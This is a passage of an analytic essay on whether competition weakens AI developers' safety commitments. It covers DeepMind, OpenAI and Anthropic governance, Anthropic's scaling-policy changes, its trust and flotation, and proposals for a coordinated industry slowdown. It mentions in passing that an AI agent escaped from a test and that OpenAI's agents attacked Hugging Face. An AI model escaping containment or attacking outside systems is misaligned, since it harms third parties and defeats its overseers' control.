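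The summer of 2026 does not clearly fit any of these rows, because all the developers kept growing. But a customer alarmed by OpenAI's agents had few leading suppliers to choose from that had not had a similar incident.

Public hostility to AI already affects careful and careless developers alike, because all the large developers need data centres. Khaleej Times says AI arguably helped Democrats who are sceptical of data centres win heavily in the November midterm elections. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity, water and land, so it would probably exist even if no AI agent had ever escaped from a test.

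### Damage beyond the reach of insurance

Insurance could make carelessness expensive before anyone is hurt, because insurers charge riskier customers more. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and had to pay for all of it, full insurance would cost at least $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $500 million a year in premiums, so the developer would be willing to spend $100 million on it.

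But if insurers could cover only the first $10 billion of damage, the same calculation gives a premium of $10 million, and the safeguard would save just $5 million a year in premiums. The premium would reflect only a hundredth of the danger to the public, which would be as great as before.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News. The lack of expertise matters even for smaller accidents. Fire insurers know from long experience that sprinklers reduce claims. Insurers with no comparable record for AI may charge careful developers as much as careless ones.

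A very large developer has more of its own money to lose, so growth can give a company a selfish reason to be more careful. The weapons filter that lost money for a hypothetical company worth $1 billion would pay for itself at one worth more than $1 trillion, even without insurance, if courts made the company pay for a $100 billion disaster. But the victims would have to prove that the company's model had caused the harm, and the damage would have to be less than the company could pay.

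No developer could pay for the worst disasters. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Shares in a careful developer and a careless one would also perform identically, so this risk gives an investor who cares only about returns no reason to prefer the careful developer.

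## Whether founders' commitments last as their companies grow

A cautious company can survive competition but become less cautious. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all feared what advanced AI might do and tried to bind their companies to developing it carefully. All three companies are still at the frontier, but each has lost or weakened at least one of its founders' commitments. According to the selection argument, pressure from competitors caused these changes. Other possible causes are the need for capital, changed beliefs about risk, personal conflict and politics.

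### DeepMind under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When Google bought it in January 2014, for a reported $650 million, they asked Google not to use their technology for military purposes and to have an ethics board oversee it. They had reportedly turned down more money from Facebook, partly because it would not accept such a board.

Google never named the board's members. By most accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk did not trust Google to safeguard the technology, so later that year he helped found OpenAI, which became Google's most important competitor.

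DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. A council made up mostly of Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's dependence on its owner's money probably explains this failure better than competition does. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's founders could not bargain very hard while they needed that much money from their owner. The talks also ended more than a year and a half before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots.

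Competition clearly affected DeepMind afterwards. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. The merger ended much of DeepMind's remaining separation from Google, though it also gave Hassabis more say over Google's own AI than he would have had running an independent DeepMind.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis co-signed the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The competition it described was between countries as much as between companies.

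### OpenAI and its non-profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that it would not have to earn a return for investors. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only a little over $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a business under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit.

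OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. This need for capital was therefore the immediate cause, but it is hard to separate from competition, since a lab needs so much money only if it wants to keep up with its rivals.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to profit from a planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion, which the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

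WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Personal conflict seems the best explanation for the dismissal, with safety as one of the subjects on which the directors no longer believed him. Competition for staff better explains how the dispute ended, because the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not stop employees from leaving for another company.

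OpenAI had made a more specific commitment in July 2023. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. Because the amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company added more. If the total tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of it after three years.

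Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who later joined Anthropic, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

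Here competition probably did weaken a precaution from within the company, because safety experiments and products needed the same chips. But Sutskever, who led the safety team, had also voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, and that falling-out would have made it harder for his team to get scarce chips.

OpenAI next removed its profit caps. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that idea in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation without caps. The non-profit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders'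 interests when they decide on safety and security.

Altman justified dropping the caps by saying they had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. Investors' terms made the change urgent. Two state officials, however, preserved part of what the founders had promised.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, put their best-known commitment in the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, published in September 2023 when the company was worth about $4 billion, set levels of danger for AI models and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models got ahead of the safeguards (quoted in itbb, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). One longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds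 them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens safely.

Anthropic's board could rewrite the company's safety policy, so the commitments in it were not permanently binding. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under stricter safeguards, the company narrowed the policy's security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model.

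The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company may still delay a model if it has a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop while rivals are close. It also committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk.

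Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve the strongest security alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone.

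Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, and that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have rivals. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told Time that Anthropic's change suggested safety methods were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He feared that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Competition is the best-supported cause, since Anthropic gave it as a reason. The need for capital explains less, because the company had raised $30 billion earlier that month, although it would need far more later. Its staff were also still worried about AI. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying in September that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put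 the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent. Anthropic seems to have changed its beliefs about what one company's pause could achieve.

Politics probably contributed to the change too, because the original policy made more sense if governments were going to turn such promises into law. The new version appeared in the week of Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon. But the company rejected the Pentagon's terms days later, so it seems unlikely that it had become less willing to resist pressure in general.

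Anthropic also kept taking some precautions that slowed it down after it dropped the promise. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, it paused training of a next-generation flagship model for more than a month over security concerns. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered a critic of the changed pledge by saying that delaying the Mythos models had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both are company statements, and Amodei had a reputation to defend. Still, if they are accurate, Anthropic gave up time in a race when no rule forced it to.

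The company also tells investors that it chose not to develop image and video generators to free computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This choice is weaker evidence of sacrifice, since a developer short of chips might stay out of those markets purely for profit.

Anthropic's development has not slowed overall. Amodei told CNBC that AI now lets the company drive at 200 miles an hour where it used to drive at 60, and that it might choose 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building models properly. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* cites this alongside a METR report that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If 60 stands for last year's speed, METR's estimate would be 120, so a company can stay below the speed it could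 reach and still go faster every year.

### What the trust and the founders can block

Anthropic's other safeguard against commercial pressure is its ownership structure, which divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders. The trust has five trustees and holds one special share, which it cannot sell and which lets it elect directors. Another special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of ordinary votes.

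Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust is meant to fill four. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors outright and nominates the fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that fourth director. The founders will probably control the committee. Stock exchange rules normally call for independent directors on such a committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it.

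| Who | Can do | Cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove three directors, and nominate a fourth | Dismiss the chief executive, or secure the fourth director |
| The founders | Elect the other three directors and defeat shareholder proposals | Remove the trust's directors or dissolve the trust |
| Public shareholders | Vote, and sell their shares | Outvote the founders |

Suppose three of the trust's four nominees on the board want to delay a model for two months of extra tests, and the three directors elected by the founders want to release it. The fourth nominee then decides. If that director votes for the delay, the founders can accept it or try to dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto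 Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over this kind of delay, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee".

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1 percent of ordinary votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dissolving the trust requires all seven, so any one founder could prevent it by siding with the trustees. The founders' own ordinary shares bring their total to about 61 percent, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

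In the reverse case, where the founders want the delay and investors object, investors can't replace them. The structure therefore protects cautious founders from shareholders much better than it protects the public from founders who stop being cautious. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, one of the murkier points is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

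The trust's appointees have rarely held a majority on Anthropic's board. They first gained one on April 14, 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes. One of them resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side. The trust had still not filled the seat on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026). Under the rules at that time, the chief executive could break a tied vote. loops adds that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check what else limited the trustees.

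The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be better at spotting a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model needs two more months of tests.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether competition, including from permissive Chinese models, will make American developers rethink their safeguards.

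The founders' share begins to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain in the group that controls it. A founder leaves that group by quitting, dying or selling too many shares. Once the share begins to lapse, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers. The trust will have more power after that, but most of the people who made the original promises will have left by then.

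### The flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to The National. Each founder sold about $280 million worth of shares.

At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (ANI, *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure*).

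Taken literally, the pledge goes further than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, because it makes no exception for rivals that keep going. It is also hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which, according to thezvi, Anthropic commits to only one part of a slowdown on its own, accepting outside evaluators. The pledge does not define confidence or let anyone outside the company decide what counts as confidence, so Anthropic could technically keep it by lowering its own standard.

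Amodei also said the money strengthened the company's resolve. The sale of new shares certainly gave it more financial slack, raising its reserves from almost $132 billion at the end of June to about $237 billion, not counting what it has earned and spent since then.

Anthropic has roughly $500 billion in computing contracts that it cannot cancel, according to the Los Angeles Times, including $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. thezvi puts all its computing commitments at about $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, these totals come to $50 billion or $80 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year.

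The reserves alone would cover nearly five years of payments on the lower count and about three on the higher one, so Anthropic can afford to delay a model for months. If it pays $80 billion a year for chips and a pause leaves half of them idle for a month, the idle chips would cost about $3.3 billion, or 1.4 percent of its reserves. Losing its lead would probably cost more.

Anthropic's cash gives it room for short pauses, but its chip contracts will make it less willing to accept a slower pace for years at a time. It signed them expecting to grow. If revenue stopped growing, it would not cover even the chip payments on the higher count, let alone salaries and other expenses. Amazon and Google hold shares with no ordinary votes, but Anthropic needs their chips and owes them money whatever happens.

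By NPR's figures, Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, and the flotation allowed those who are not founders to sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. In 2023, OpenAI employees with shares to sell helped bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Anthropic's employees would likewise lose money if a long delay drove down the share price, and the founders may need their votes to overrule the trust.

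The share structure weakens that comparison, because employees' votes on special matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. The founders have also promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. But each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, which would leave over $4 billion after the donation, and people who want to give away a fortune may also want it to grow first.

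## Whether cautious developers can change the terms of competition

The selection argument assumes that a cautious founder cannot change what customers, staff and investors reward. Anthropic's founders hoped to change it. A careful company that succeeded might set an example that its rivals have to follow, agree with them to slow down, or help write a law that binds every developer.

### The race to the top

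Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the first of these plans a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to make other companies adopt them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

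Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5 million a year and attracts recruits worth $8 million a year, whom the developer's only rival would otherwise have hired. The table shows how the developer fares compared with when neither company takes the precaution.

| | Rival does without it | Rival adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does without it | $0 | −$8 million |
| Developer adopts it | +$3 million | −$5 million |

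Each developer is better off adopting the precaution, whatever its rival does. Both end up $5 million poorer, but neither can drop the precaution without losing more in staff than it saves. If the recruits were worth only $3 million, however, the first developer to adopt the precaution would lose $2 million, and the other would have no reason to copy it. The theory therefore works only if recruits care a good deal about a precaution and can tell which developers take it.

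There is some evidence that Anthropic attracts staff. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature, counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who went the other way. But Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, and the count doesn't show how many people came for the safety work and how many came for the money.

Amodei's account is a company statement, and he does not name a practice that spread in this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that it can lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about Anthropic's practices, because candidates who want to fit in there have a reason to praise them.

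Amodei admits that staying at the front gives a company more power to raise its rivals' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that rivals then copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and that Anthropic's idea of the "top" is still far too low. He also notes that Amodei thinks the plan works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

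### What rivals copied from Anthropic's safety policy

The best test of the theory is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to write such policies.

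Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for its rivals' safety policies. The British government had asked leading developers to set out theirs before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and companies may have written them partly to satisfy governments. But Anthropic had shown what such a policy could look like, and its rivals used the same basic design, in which a dangerous ability in a model triggers stronger safeguards.

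At first they copied the format more than the commitments. OpenAI's trial version did firmly commit the company not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's first version described dangerous levels of ability and possible responses but committed the company to very little.

The policies later affected some releases. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards against biological weapons on a new model, and OpenAI did much the same two months later with an agent for ChatGPT. Customers have little reason to pay for such safeguards, so this is evidence for Amodei's theory, though the two companies' systems may have reached the same level of risk at about the same time.

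Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards have also spread. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic employee's personal views, notes that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if everyone adopted them. That April, OpenAI said it might loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully add to the danger.

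The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opens with recommendations for the industry and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

These clauses are honest, since a company could rewrite its policy anyway. But if several developers have them, one careless rival can allow all the others to relax their policies. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players similarly tended to follow their rival's last choice. The race to the top may therefore have spread a habit of matching rivals, which protects the public only as long as no frontier developer defects.

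### The calls for a common pace

By 2026 Amodei no longer thought that example was enough. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In late July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories wanted a way to slow down together, with proof that everyone was doing so, in case AI began to automate AI research. They said no such mechanism existed because every company and country feels pressure not to slow down first. Notebookcheck stresses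 that the letter did not ask anybody to stop.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the signatories were engineers and executives close to the frontier, whereas outside critics had led earlier appeals. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, but 330 worked at OpenAI and 191 at Google, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

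His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

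Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

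Altman's pledge is the clearest example of a race to the top, because a rival publicly matched a named precaution within hours. The pledge has been harder to keep. According to thezvi, by December the developers were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Why slowing down together is different

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how large the gains from cooperating can be. An example is the earlier case of two teams that do not know anyone's capability, assuming each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster or a rival's success at 0.

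| What the teams do | First team's expected value | Second team's expected value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Both choose complete safety | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| The second team cheats on the agreement | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |

An agreement doubles the value each team can expect. If the second team cheats, it gains less than a tenth more, so even a modest penalty would deter it, but the first team loses a third of its value. Each team therefore needs to know that the other is keeping its word, and Amodei's evaluators are meant to check this. The temptation to cheat may be greater in a real race, since a developer with a decisive lead could make far more money than one that shares the market.

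Antitrust law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly help the public. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, others stop work on similar models, and everybody resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because antitrust law mainly targets agreements. The risk grows as companies commit more firmly to pausing together. Developers therefore face the least legal risk when they slow down alone, which is also when slowing down puts them at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

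### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down alone

Anthropic's prospectus takes the same position as the essay, thezvi found, and the evaluators are the only measure it commits the company to unilaterally. It also warns that precautions may make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This warning is close to the selection argument's third premise, though many of the risks that lawyers list in a prospectus never occur.

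Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic takes the opposite view and says it expects the market to reward safe and trustworthy AI, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic also says its safety work is resource-intensive and its return uncertain.

Delay worries Anthropic, perhaps because more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month delay would not necessarily cost it that much revenue, since many customers switch to a new model simply because it is available. Most of those customers would probably keep paying for the old model if every developer slowed down, but they could buy a newer one from a rival if only Anthropic did.

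Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay. The company said his call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. This distinction is consistent with his concern in the essay about AI that builds AI, but it also let Anthropic make the call without delaying the model it needed to compete with OpenAI's Astra.

### Sincere appeal or self-interest

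When founders call for a common slowdown instead of slowing down on their own, it suggests that they expect to lose ground by acting alone. This supports the selection argument, although it is evidence of what founders believe about competition, not of what would happen to a company that slowed down. Founders might also want a common slowdown because one company's restraint does little good if a rival builds the same dangerous model a few months later. That reason would apply even if a company could slow down without losing ground.

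Critics think the appeals serve the companies that make them. Huxiu reports the accusation that Anthropic uses safety as a cover for driving out competitors. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings that September might be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

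If the critics are right, the appeals are weaker evidence that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. A leading company gains from any rule that keeps its rivals behind it, so it might ask for a common slowdown even if slowing down alone would do it little harm. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them.

This does not explain why people at companies further behind joined in. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, and some of Meta's staff signed the letter, although a freeze would have left their companies behind. It is also unclear why Amodei, if he was marketing, would choose a message that sent AI shares down sharply two months before he sold some. But a developer risks little by supporting a slowdown it expects the president to refuse. Actions that cost a developer money when its rivals do nothing are better evidence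 of sincerity, and Amodei's plan includes few of these apart from the access for evaluators.

### A rule that binds everyone

A law can make a precaution profitable by punishing companies that skip it. The weapons filter in the earlier example lost its developer $4.7 million a year, including about $0.2 million in profit from users it drove away. If every rival needed the same filter, those users might stay, and the loss would be $4.5 million. The developer would then install the filter if

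chance of being caught × fine > $4.5 million

An inspector who caught one offender in ten would need to impose fines of more than $45 million. Since rivals would face the same cost, the developer could also charge each of its million users $5 more a year with less fear of losing them.

Existing fines are much smaller. SB 53, a 2025 California law that Anthropic endorsed, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone gives a large developer little reason to comply, though it may still do so to protect its reputation.

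Amodei wants federal legislation that would require developers to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set a pace for frontier development as a whole. Customers and regulators can learn from an audit whether a company has done what it claims, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it.

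Under liability, by contrast, the company itself decides which precautions are worth taking to avoid damages. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with the support of the non-profit Fathom, would have combined liability with certification. Under the original bill, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence if somebody sued over an injury.

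Suppose a developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages. Its expected cost is $1 million a year, so it could justify spending up to that much on extra precautions to earn a certificate that shielded it from those damages. But once certified, it would gain no further legal protection by being more careful than the certifier required. A weak standard could therefore leave the public worse off than ordinary liability would.

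In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. That position is hard to explain as self-interest, since Anthropic is among the companies with the most to lose in court.

### Whether rules favour large firms

Safety rules can protect large companies from small ones because much of the cost of compliance is the same for both. A $10 million annual audit would take 10 percent of revenue at a company with $100 million in annual revenue, but about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors might then stop funding newcomers. The remaining companies would have more slack, but they wouldn't have to use it for caution.

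Lawmakers can exempt small companies from safety rules. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The same audit would cost these companies at most 2 percent of revenue. But a small company can release a dangerous model too, so an exemption that protects competition also reduces safety somewhat. Large firms can also gain by shaping the rules. The columnist Michael Hiltzik argues in the Los Angeles Times that the regulation the big AI companies prefer amounts to self-regulation.

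A law that applied only in the United States would also leave foreign developers free to keep going. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones, and several of the best come from China. If American developers halved their pace while these rivals kept theirs, the gap would close in eight months. It might take longer, because the followers also learn from the leaders and would have less to copy. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips away from China while seeking an agreement with it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer slowdown would depend more on those controls working.
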